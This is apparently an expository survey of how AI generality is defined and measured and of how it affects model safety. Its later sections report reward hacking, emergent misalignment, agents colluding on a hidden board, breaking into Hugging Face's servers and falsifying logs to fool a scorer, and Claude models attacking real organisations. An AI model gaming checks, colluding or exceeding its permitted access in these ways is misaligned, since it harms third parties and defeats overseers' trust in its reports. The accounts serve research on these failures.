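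The common factor may reflect a single underlying ability that improves performance on everything, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Either would produce high correlations. Epoch AI took the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's concentration on coding had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. It saw stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries.

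Progress over time also inflates the correlations, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Suppose an old model scores 10% in both law and chemistry, and a new one scores 90% in both. The two subjects will appear closely related even if separate teams produced the two improvements and strength in law doesn't predict strength in chemistry among current models.

Researchers don't agree on the number of factors either. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies of language models' scores, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors and one by Ilić that found a single factor. Such results depend on which models and tests the researchers include. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the Epoch index measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not the same thing.

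Even a perfect correlation would apply only to the tests in the sample. Chollet compared *g* with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and do sit-ups well, so a statistician would find a general factor of fitness. That factor would not show that a fit person could survive on Venus, because the sample included only things that human bodies can do. Benchmarks are also a selection, since researchers write tests for things that people care about and developers work to improve their scores on them. ARC-AGI-3 showed this limit in practice. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics but scored 7.8% on the benchmark's simple games, partly because of the interface.

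### Capability and generality as separate quantities

An average score also doesn't show whether a system fails at hard tasks or at whole subjects. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed measuring these two kinds of failure separately. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low.

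Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh,

spread S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh,

generality = 1/S.

Capability is the area under the curve that plots success rate against task difficulty. Spread is zero if the curve stays at 100% up to some difficulty and then drops straight to zero. Spread grows if the system fails easy tasks while solving harder ones.

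For example, suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and that 60% of the tasks at every level are mathematics. System A solves every task up to difficulty 6 and none above it, while system B solves all the mathematics and nothing else. Both have a capability of 6. For A, M is 18, so the spread is √(36 − 36) = 0 and generality is infinite. For B, M is 30, so the spread is √(60 − 36), or about 4.9, and generality is about 0.2. The measure therefore distinguishes A, a generalist limited to easier tasks, from B, a specialist in mathematics, even though their average scores are the same.

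Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors found real systems like B. They compared 48 people and 12 computer programs on letter series, in which the solver continues a sequence of letters or fills a gap in it. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they missed easy series with other patterns. In a maze test with 496 people, capability and generality were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03).

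Unlike a common factor, this measure doesn't require comparing a population of systems. But it records only what a system can do, so it would give full credit for skills that developers had produced with built-in knowledge or training data. Someone must also choose the tasks and rate the difficulty of each one. If the test contained only mathematics, System B would solve every task and would also have infinite generality.

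## 2024–2026: the dispute over whether any intelligence is general

Anyone who measures generality has to choose which tasks to count, and a public argument in December 2025 stemmed from the same choice. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as a leading AI researcher at Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said people use the term for human-level intelligence, but humans are specialists who only seem general to themselves. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, his main example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory and speed to search through many sequences of moves.

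Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called the human brain and AI foundation models (large networks with broad pretraining) approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Hassabis argued that brains and foundation models could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

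According to Columbia Engineering, LeCun said in an earlier talk that human-level machine intelligence was possible, but that he hated the term "artificial general intelligence".

### Learning anything in principle

Hassabis's criterion is very easy to meet. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and a few lines of code could make it try every possible program until one fitted the data. With unlimited time, it would find a program for any computable pattern. Nobody would call the laptop generally intelligent, because it would take far too long to solve any interesting problem. People find good explanations faster, and the comparison with Turing machines doesn't account for that difference.

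LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argued that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, limits on memory, time and attention restrict them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. Counting supports this. A rule that gives a yes or no for every possible set of answers to 60 yes-or-no questions is a table with 2^60 rows, or about 10^18. A brain or computer with 10^15 bits of memory could store fewer than one in 2^(10^18) of all such rules.

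However, the same is true of every machine anyone could build, and almost all the missing rules are patternless tables that no learner could work out from examples. Being unable to learn them doesn't make humans specialists in any useful sense. The important questions are how many problems with a pattern people can learn, and whether another system could learn more.

Chess is weak evidence against the generality of human intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is not objectively good at chess, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. This is a fair point about his level, but people can still learn chess, along with thousands of other games. The generality measure of Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors distinguishes a low ceiling on difficulty from a narrow range of tasks.

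Hassabis also pointed out that people evolved for hunting and gathering and went on to invent chess, science and the 747. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Aircraft design is hard to fit into that range. If it relies on evolved abilities such as planning and spatial reasoning, then those abilities extend far beyond the tasks they evolved for, which is close to what Hassabis means by "general".

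### When specialists win

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that uses its limited energy on a finite set of tasks should outperform one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, because each task's share in the second system approaches zero. They conclude that generality over everything computable is not feasible.

The argument assumes that every task needs its own share. There are infinitely many addition problems, but one short procedure solves them all, given enough time and paper. How much a generalist loses therefore depends on how much its tasks have in common.

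Suppose that learning any one of ten tasks from scratch takes 100 units of computation, 80 of which go to learning knowledge that all ten tasks share. Training ten specialists takes 1,000 units, while training one system on all ten tasks takes 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. The single system therefore takes much less computation if a laboratory needs all ten tasks, but a laboratory that needs only one should build a specialist, which takes 100 units. If the tasks shared no knowledge, both approaches would take 1,000 units and the generalist would have no advantage.

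Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when they share structure. They also point to negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a network worse at another because the tasks need the same limited capacity or require conflicting changes to its parameters. In the experiments described earlier, adding environments improved DiscoRL's learning rules, but Gato's experience of other tasks didn't help it learn Boxing.

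Their favourite example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. They expect that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would not match a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each task to a different part of its network. That qualification makes the prediction difficult to test, because if a general system did match the specialist, one could always say that some part of it had specialised. For a user, a system that does both jobs well is more general than one that does only one, however its network divides the work. The prediction would be clearer if it compared two systems with the same total computation and data, one trained on a single task and one on many.

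### Rival definitions and Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose three tests for a definition of AGI. The goal it sets must be achievable in theory, the definition must be consistent (anything it calls general must really be general), and there must be a clear way to measure progress. They also sort definitions by which tasks count and by whether a system must already be able to do those tasks or only be able to learn them.

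One definition they reject, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), requires a system to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This is a more definite standard than Russell's groups of humans. The table compares this definition with four others.

| Definition | What the system must do | Over which range | Objection from Goldfeder and colleagues |
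|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals | All computable environments | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Chollet | Acquire skills efficiently | A stated range of tasks, in practice human ones | Inconsistent, because he grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
| Hassabis | Perform tasks | Nearly every cognitive task humans can do | Inconsistent, because it leaves out physical and non-human tasks |
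| OpenAI | Outperform humans | Most economically valuable work | Impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match or exceed an educated adult | Human cognitive abilities | Inconsistent, because human cognition is not general |

The charges of inconsistency all depend on reading "general" as "unlimited". People rarely use the word that way. A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every illness. A definition that states its range isn't contradictory just because that range is limited.

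Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. The researchers would measure an SAI by how quickly it learns new tasks. They don't require a particular design, but they favour systems that learn a model of the world from unlabelled data. They also want engineers to combine specialised modules instead of relying on one architecture.

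SAI is still general only over a chosen range of tasks. It is close to Russell's 2022 definition of general-purpose AI as systems that quickly learn to do well wherever humans can, but it sets a higher standard and adds non-human tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues say SAI is most similar to Chollet's definition, though they object to his word "general" and his use of humans as the benchmark.

SAI also has difficulty meeting the requirement that progress be measurable. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define usefulness, and say the definition makes little difference to their argument. But it greatly affects any measurement of learning speed, which is an average that depends on which tasks are included and how they are weighted. Their emphasis on speed is more valuable than the new name, for the reasons Chollet gave.

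### Has human-level general intelligence arrived?

In the same month, four researchers at the University of California San Diego reached almost the opposite conclusion from LeCun's. In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for their university, they define general intelligence by breadth (ability in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those areas).

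Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels:

- **Turing test:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study at the same university in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.
- **Expert:** gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
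- **Superhuman:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judge that leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly anyone meets it. They also don't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design or a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the *Nature* comment as an example of confusion about AGI. They prefer the "coffee test" of Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Hawking could not physically have made the coffee, so the test measures more than intelligence, but it does measure whether a system can cope with an unfamiliar place, which written exams largely don't.

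Chen and colleagues want to judge machines by the same kind of evidence we use for people. Chollet rejected this comparison because developers can increase a machine's skill by training it on more data. A related criticism is that language models only recombine their training text and so must fail on new problems. Chen and colleagues answer it by pointing to the models' performance, but they treat speed and efficiency as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it. On Chollet's definition, or for SAI, a system that needs a library's worth of text to learn what a student learns from one textbook falls short because it learns too inefficiently.

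*Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes Chen and colleagues for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two terms meant the same. The second term now names a milestone with its own definitions, several of which concern economic output, so evidence that a model has broad, human-like competence doesn't show that it has met all of them.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

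In January 2026 Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, proposed that every claim about AGI should state what it is relative to. In his framework, an agent's generality is

G = average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from a distribution μ.

Here Π is the score of agent A on a task, and B is a budget that limits computation, memory, examples, time and the use of tools. He argues that without μ and B, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined, neither true nor false. Calling the system "human-level" doesn't define the claim, because people differ widely and nobody has fixed which tasks, tools and resources to compare. Calling it "able to solve any problem" doesn't either. Unrestricted problems include some that no program can solve, and if someone restricts them, the claim's meaning depends entirely on which problems are left.

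The formula is close to the weighted sum used earlier to explain what "general" leaves open, but adds a budget. The budget is useful because GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the memory features that testers allowed, so two people could agree about the games and still report very different results.

Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the distribution of tasks can destroy a system's status as an AGI. How alarming this is depends on how one sets the pass mark. One of his measures is the highest score that a system reaches on at least a stated share of tasks. Suppose that share is 95%, and a system scores 0.9 on 95% of tasks and 0 on the rest. The measure is then 0.9. If the failing tasks become slightly more common, at 5.1%, the measure drops to 0, even though the system hasn't changed. The average score has no such cut-off, so it only falls from 0.855 to 0.854.

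His other main result is that no computable procedure can correctly decide for every system whether it is an AGI. Like the similar proof about harmful programs, this result still allows partial answers. If a system passes 900 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random, its true success rate on that distribution is probably between 88% and 92%. The estimate does not apply to tasks from another distribution.

### Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

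Majumdar's argument leaves room for AGI once someone specifies the tasks. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) goes much further. It claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that as situations become more complex, it would need more resources than could be available.

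They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and access to every learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of a situation and something a human might do in it. Dr Ingenia has to find a program of limited size that chooses an acceptable behaviour with a probability of at least

|Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set that a human might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, though not too fast. If there are two behaviours, one of them acceptable, and ε is 1/n, then a program for 100-bit situations has to be right only 51% of the time, and Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program reliably.

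The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 to be intractable. A solver receives examples that pair a string x with a single bit y, and knows that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program below a certain size predicts y perfectly from x, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to determine which. The argument then runs as follows:

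1. Suppose a fast method exists for Dr Ingenia's task.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating x as a situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. Dr Ingenia's fast method therefore can't exist.

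A problem can be intractable because, for example, the computation required doubles with every extra bit in the description of a situation. Going from 20 bits to 120 would then multiply the computation by 2^100, or about 10^30. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that behaves differently from people under rigorous testing. They would not count GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test as strong evidence against this conclusion.

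Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in step 2. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that an efficient program can sample. A method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on those examples, in which case step 4 might give the wrong answer and the contradiction would disappear. The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but not that they all fail on human behaviour.

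Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, although neural networks have learned to do it. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. The proof does not account for the structure in real data. For example, human chess moves follow the rules of chess, whereas a cryptographic hash function is designed to scramble its input into output that looks patternless.

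Someone could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes unlearnable patterns too. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every algorithm, and notes that their written working might make the patterns easier to learn. Some human outputs are unpredictable, such as a message encrypted with a secret random key, which no learner can predict without the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so this doesn't prevent human-like intelligence.

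Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, and it closely resembles the standard reply to arguments against general-purpose AI based on the no free lunch theorems. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail even Dr Ingenia's low standard. That claim is hard to reconcile with language models, which predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, although success at one level of complexity can't refute a claim about how the required computing resources grow with complexity.

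Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to worst cases when they discuss planning, but they draw a more careful conclusion. Because some planning problems are intractable in general, they see no reason to expect broad generality to take little computation. They add that a system can often avoid the worst cases by exploiting the structure of its particular problem.

### Verbal and real disagreements

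One way to test whether a disagreement is verbal is to replace the disputed word with a description. If LeCun and Hassabis stopped using "general", both could accept that humans learn a wide range of tasks, that these are only a tiny fraction of all computable tasks, and that computers beat humans at chess. Much of the dispute between Chen et al. and Goldfeder et al. is also verbal. They disagree about whether a system must have a body or learn quickly to count as AGI, which no experiment could settle.

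They do make different predictions about which systems will succeed. LeCun expects language models to fail because they can't represent the physical world well by predicting tokens, and because their errors accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and no mistake is ever repaired, then

P(n steps without an error) = (1 − e)^n.

A system that makes an error on 1 in 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 10,000. If it fixes nine out of ten errors, its chance of completing 10,000 rises to about 37%. The prediction therefore depends on whether models can correct themselves. Astra, using its own memory features, scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3's multi-level games, which suggests that they can, at least in small, orderly worlds.

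Hassabis's forecast is closer to LeCun's position than their argument suggests. At Davos in January 2026, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's, and said one or two more breakthroughs might be needed (Fortune, 2026). At the same meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Amodei's predictions are easier to check than a date for AGI because they specify what work AI would do.

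### Uneven abilities

Anyone who predicts a date for AGI also assumes that a system's abilities will all reach human level at about the same time. Researchers call the abilities of current models "jagged" because a model can do better than experts at one task and worse than most people at another that looks easier. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, argued in February 2026 that this unevenness makes the idea of a single AGI moment meaningless, and that systems may already have dangerous abilities even though they are worse than people at other tasks.

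Suppose AI systems match experts at programming in year 1, at finding security flaws in year 3, at planning laboratory work in year 8 and at housework in year 20. Someone who defines AGI as matching humans at most of these tasks would announce it in year 8, while someone who requires all of them would wait until year 20. Under either definition, a hospital would have to be ready for attacks on its computers by year 3.

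## 2022–2026: what generality has done to the safety of trained models

If models become able to carry out cyberattacks as a by-product of work on something else, it is hard to give hospitals enough warning to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The company did not release the model to the public and gave access mainly to organisations that would use it to secure important software.

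### Abilities that nobody aimed for

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this skill to the model's "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means carrying out long tasks with software tools. The company's security researchers also wrote that they had not explicitly trained the model to have these capabilities, which had followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A newsletter article, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, made the broader claim that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's wording leaves room for training on closely related tasks, such as finding ordinary bugs, and the pretraining text presumably contained a great deal about security. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check the company's claim.

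The claim is plausible because the skills overlap so much. Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space for 20 letters without checking the length. A reviewer who notices that a longer name would overwrite other data has found both a bug and a possible security flaw.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

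Long tasks of this kind can make steady progress look sudden. If the success rates for each step multiply, as in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish all 32 steps in about 3% of attempts, compared with 19% at 95% and 52% at 98%. A developer who counted only completed attacks would see almost none for a long time and then a rapid rise. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues similarly argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparently abrupt gains came from all-or-nothing scoring.

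A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model. The new version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation that no model had completed before in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 AISI had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether their results reflected a new trend or a single jump.

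AISI's simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The results therefore apply to small, weakly defended networks, and AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

Some experts thought Anthropic had oversold the model. Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* called the announcement "very much a PR play". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated exploiting known flaws from finding new ones, two skills that the announcement had combined. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose sharply after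 the launch, but Anthropic was also paying for up to $100 million of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The jump in the ability to exploit software flaws therefore seems real, and Anthropic's explanation of it fits the high correlations between benchmarks that Epoch AI had found earlier. Given those correlations, developers could have expected any large gain in coding to bring some gain in hacking, though the size of that gain was harder to forecast. It is also unclear how to remove the dangerous part, since developers use the same skill to repair flaws, although some researchers propose filtering hazardous material out of the training data.

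### A narrow lesson that spread

Training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on very different subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) studied an effect they had first reported a year earlier. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. The dataset had about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. No user in these examples asked for the assistant's views on people or power.

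According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When the researchers asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. The effect appeared in several other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

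The researchers varied the dataset to find out what caused this. The table combines results from the original paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), with a summary of its controls from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

| Fine-tuning examples | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, supplied as ordinary help | Broadly misaligned |
| Secure code | No such effect |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | No such effect |
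| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |

The security class is the most informative control because the assistant still writes insecure code, but is doing what the user wants. Flawed code alone therefore isn't enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. The trigger result is worrying because someone who tested that model without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

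A model may learn such a broad lesson because training favours simple rules. Both "deceive the user" and "deceive the user, but only when writing code" fit the examples, but the second needs an extra condition. Later experiments by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues support this explanation. According to a summary in Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was more robust to disturbance, and separate training runs converged on the same internal representation of it. If this is right, the bias towards simplicity that helps one network learn many tasks also makes bad behaviour spread between them.

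Another explanation comes from OpenAI researchers, who in 2025 found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they associated with toxic characters in text. They could increase or reduce the misalignment by strengthening or weakening that pattern, and suggested that fine-tuning had made the model act more like such a character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. The simplest version of this idea doesn't easily explain the security-class control, in which the model was also trained on insecure code but suffered no such damage. The explanations can overlap, since a model might lose its usual character and take on a worse one. Betley and colleagues consider many aspects of the mechanism unresolved, and the safety experts they surveyed beforehand failed to predict the result.

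Critics of the experiment can fairly object that no company deliberately trains its assistant to sabotage customers' code, that the researchers chose the questions, and that the model answered most of them acceptably. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic addressed the first objection in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. In other tests, it then cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code for safety research.

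Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this spread, even though the model still cheated. This result closely matches the security-class control. It gives developers an easy precaution, but they need to know which environments permit cheating.

### Competence without the intended goal

It is unsurprising that training on insecure code had some bad effect, but a model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

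During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent received its reward for reaching the coin. The researchers then put the coin somewhere else. The agent's skills carried over to levels it had never seen, where it still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end instead of pursuing the intended goal.

This failure differs from those of Russell's standard model because the objective was right. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent's inductive bias determined which it learned. Similarly, the evidence did not distinguish safe responses from "saferous" ones. Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

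That remedy was easy because the researchers knew which two goals the agent might confuse. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a more general remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Suppose the coin is at the end in 99 of 100 levels and beside the start in the other. An agent that always runs to the end scores 99% on average, so training for a higher average would change it little. Its regret, the best possible score minus its own, is zero in those 99 levels but as large as it can be in the last one. A method that trains on the levels with the highest regret will therefore train on that level repeatedly.

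The researchers proved that in their setting, a policy that is nearly optimal on average can still pursue the wrong goal, while one that minimises its worst-case regret can't. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the right policy. The approach also needs a generator that can produce levels that expose the wrong goal, which is much easier for mazes than for everything people might ask of an assistant.

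Some researchers expect this problem to get worse as systems become more general. In an essay on the "sharp left turn" (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He reasoned that false beliefs lead to failures that expose them, as when a bridge built on bad physics falls down, whatever the system's goals are, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that differs from the one its designers intended. He used evolution as an analogy. Natural selection favoured having descendants, and human intelligence has since taken people to the Moon, but people also use contraception.

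Beren Millidge argued the opposite in "Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities" (2024). Judging an outcome is usually easier than achieving it. For example, a diner can tell a meal is bad without being able to cook. Human values also appear throughout the text that language models learn from, so a model may understand what people want in a situation long before it can act well in that situation.

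Some evidence supports Millidge. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, which they trained on human judgements, often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although that training included few examples of either. GPT-3 could do such tasks too but needed more careful prompts. Breadth helped here because pretraining had already taught the model other languages, which a narrow model would not have known, so the later training only had to teach it to be helpful.

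However, understanding what people want is different from being motivated by it. The insecure-code experiments also complicate the dispute, because they suggest that something like a character, good or bad, can generalise very widely. More recent evidence about good character comes from Anthropic, which found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in an evaluation it had kept out of training. How far alignment generalises therefore seems to depend a good deal on the training, which neither slogan accounts for.

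### Agents that left their task

The most serious public case of capable agents leaving their task came from a test at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

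OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, usually after receiving a task that a mistake in the benchmark had made impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents had a simple, general method of cheating within four hours. They didn't rely on it because they had read the benchmark's published description and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the method would have worked.

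Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that didn't exist. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers. METR inferred that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The investigators found that, of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, over 90% joined it quickly. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They took part because they expected it to help the group's research on cheating, and because they tended to help their "peers".

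The agents' breadth contributed to this in ways a narrow security program could not have matched. They interpreted a research paper, predicted how an evaluator would judge them, divided up work and persuaded one another to take on assignments. Their attempt to influence the scorer also resembles the tampering that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had predicted for advanced agents.

The agents' behaviour only partly matches the theory, though. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which is odd for something that maximises its own reward. Many also considered altering the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. But in the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason was to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Although the motive makes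 no difference to the break-in Hugging Face suffered, the findings are better evidence of determined cheating on a test than of agents trying to escape human control.

The inquiry had limits that bear on any conclusion about generality. OpenAI defined the period it covered, and the questions the two sides agreed on did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could not run new tests on the main model. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both pointed to their reinforcement learning environments, which can reward a model for cheating, as a source of such problems.

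Anthropic's own cases involved single agents. In four incidents, Claude models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. A configuration mistake had given the models internet access, though they had been told they had none. Anthropic at first explained the attacks mainly as operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation, but later withdrew that explanation as too strong.

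Anthropic came to this view after replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic describes this as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, and found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their exercise. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out an attack.

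### Testing a system without a fixed purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing their models when these incidents occurred, and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres had argued in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024) that such gaps in testing are unavoidable for systems with no defined scope. Engineers normally state what a product is for and the conditions in which it should work, such as a bridge's maximum load or an electronic component's temperature range, then test it under those conditions. A system meant to do anything, anywhere, has no standard conditions of use, so Gebru and Torres concluded that nobody can properly test its safety. They urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks.

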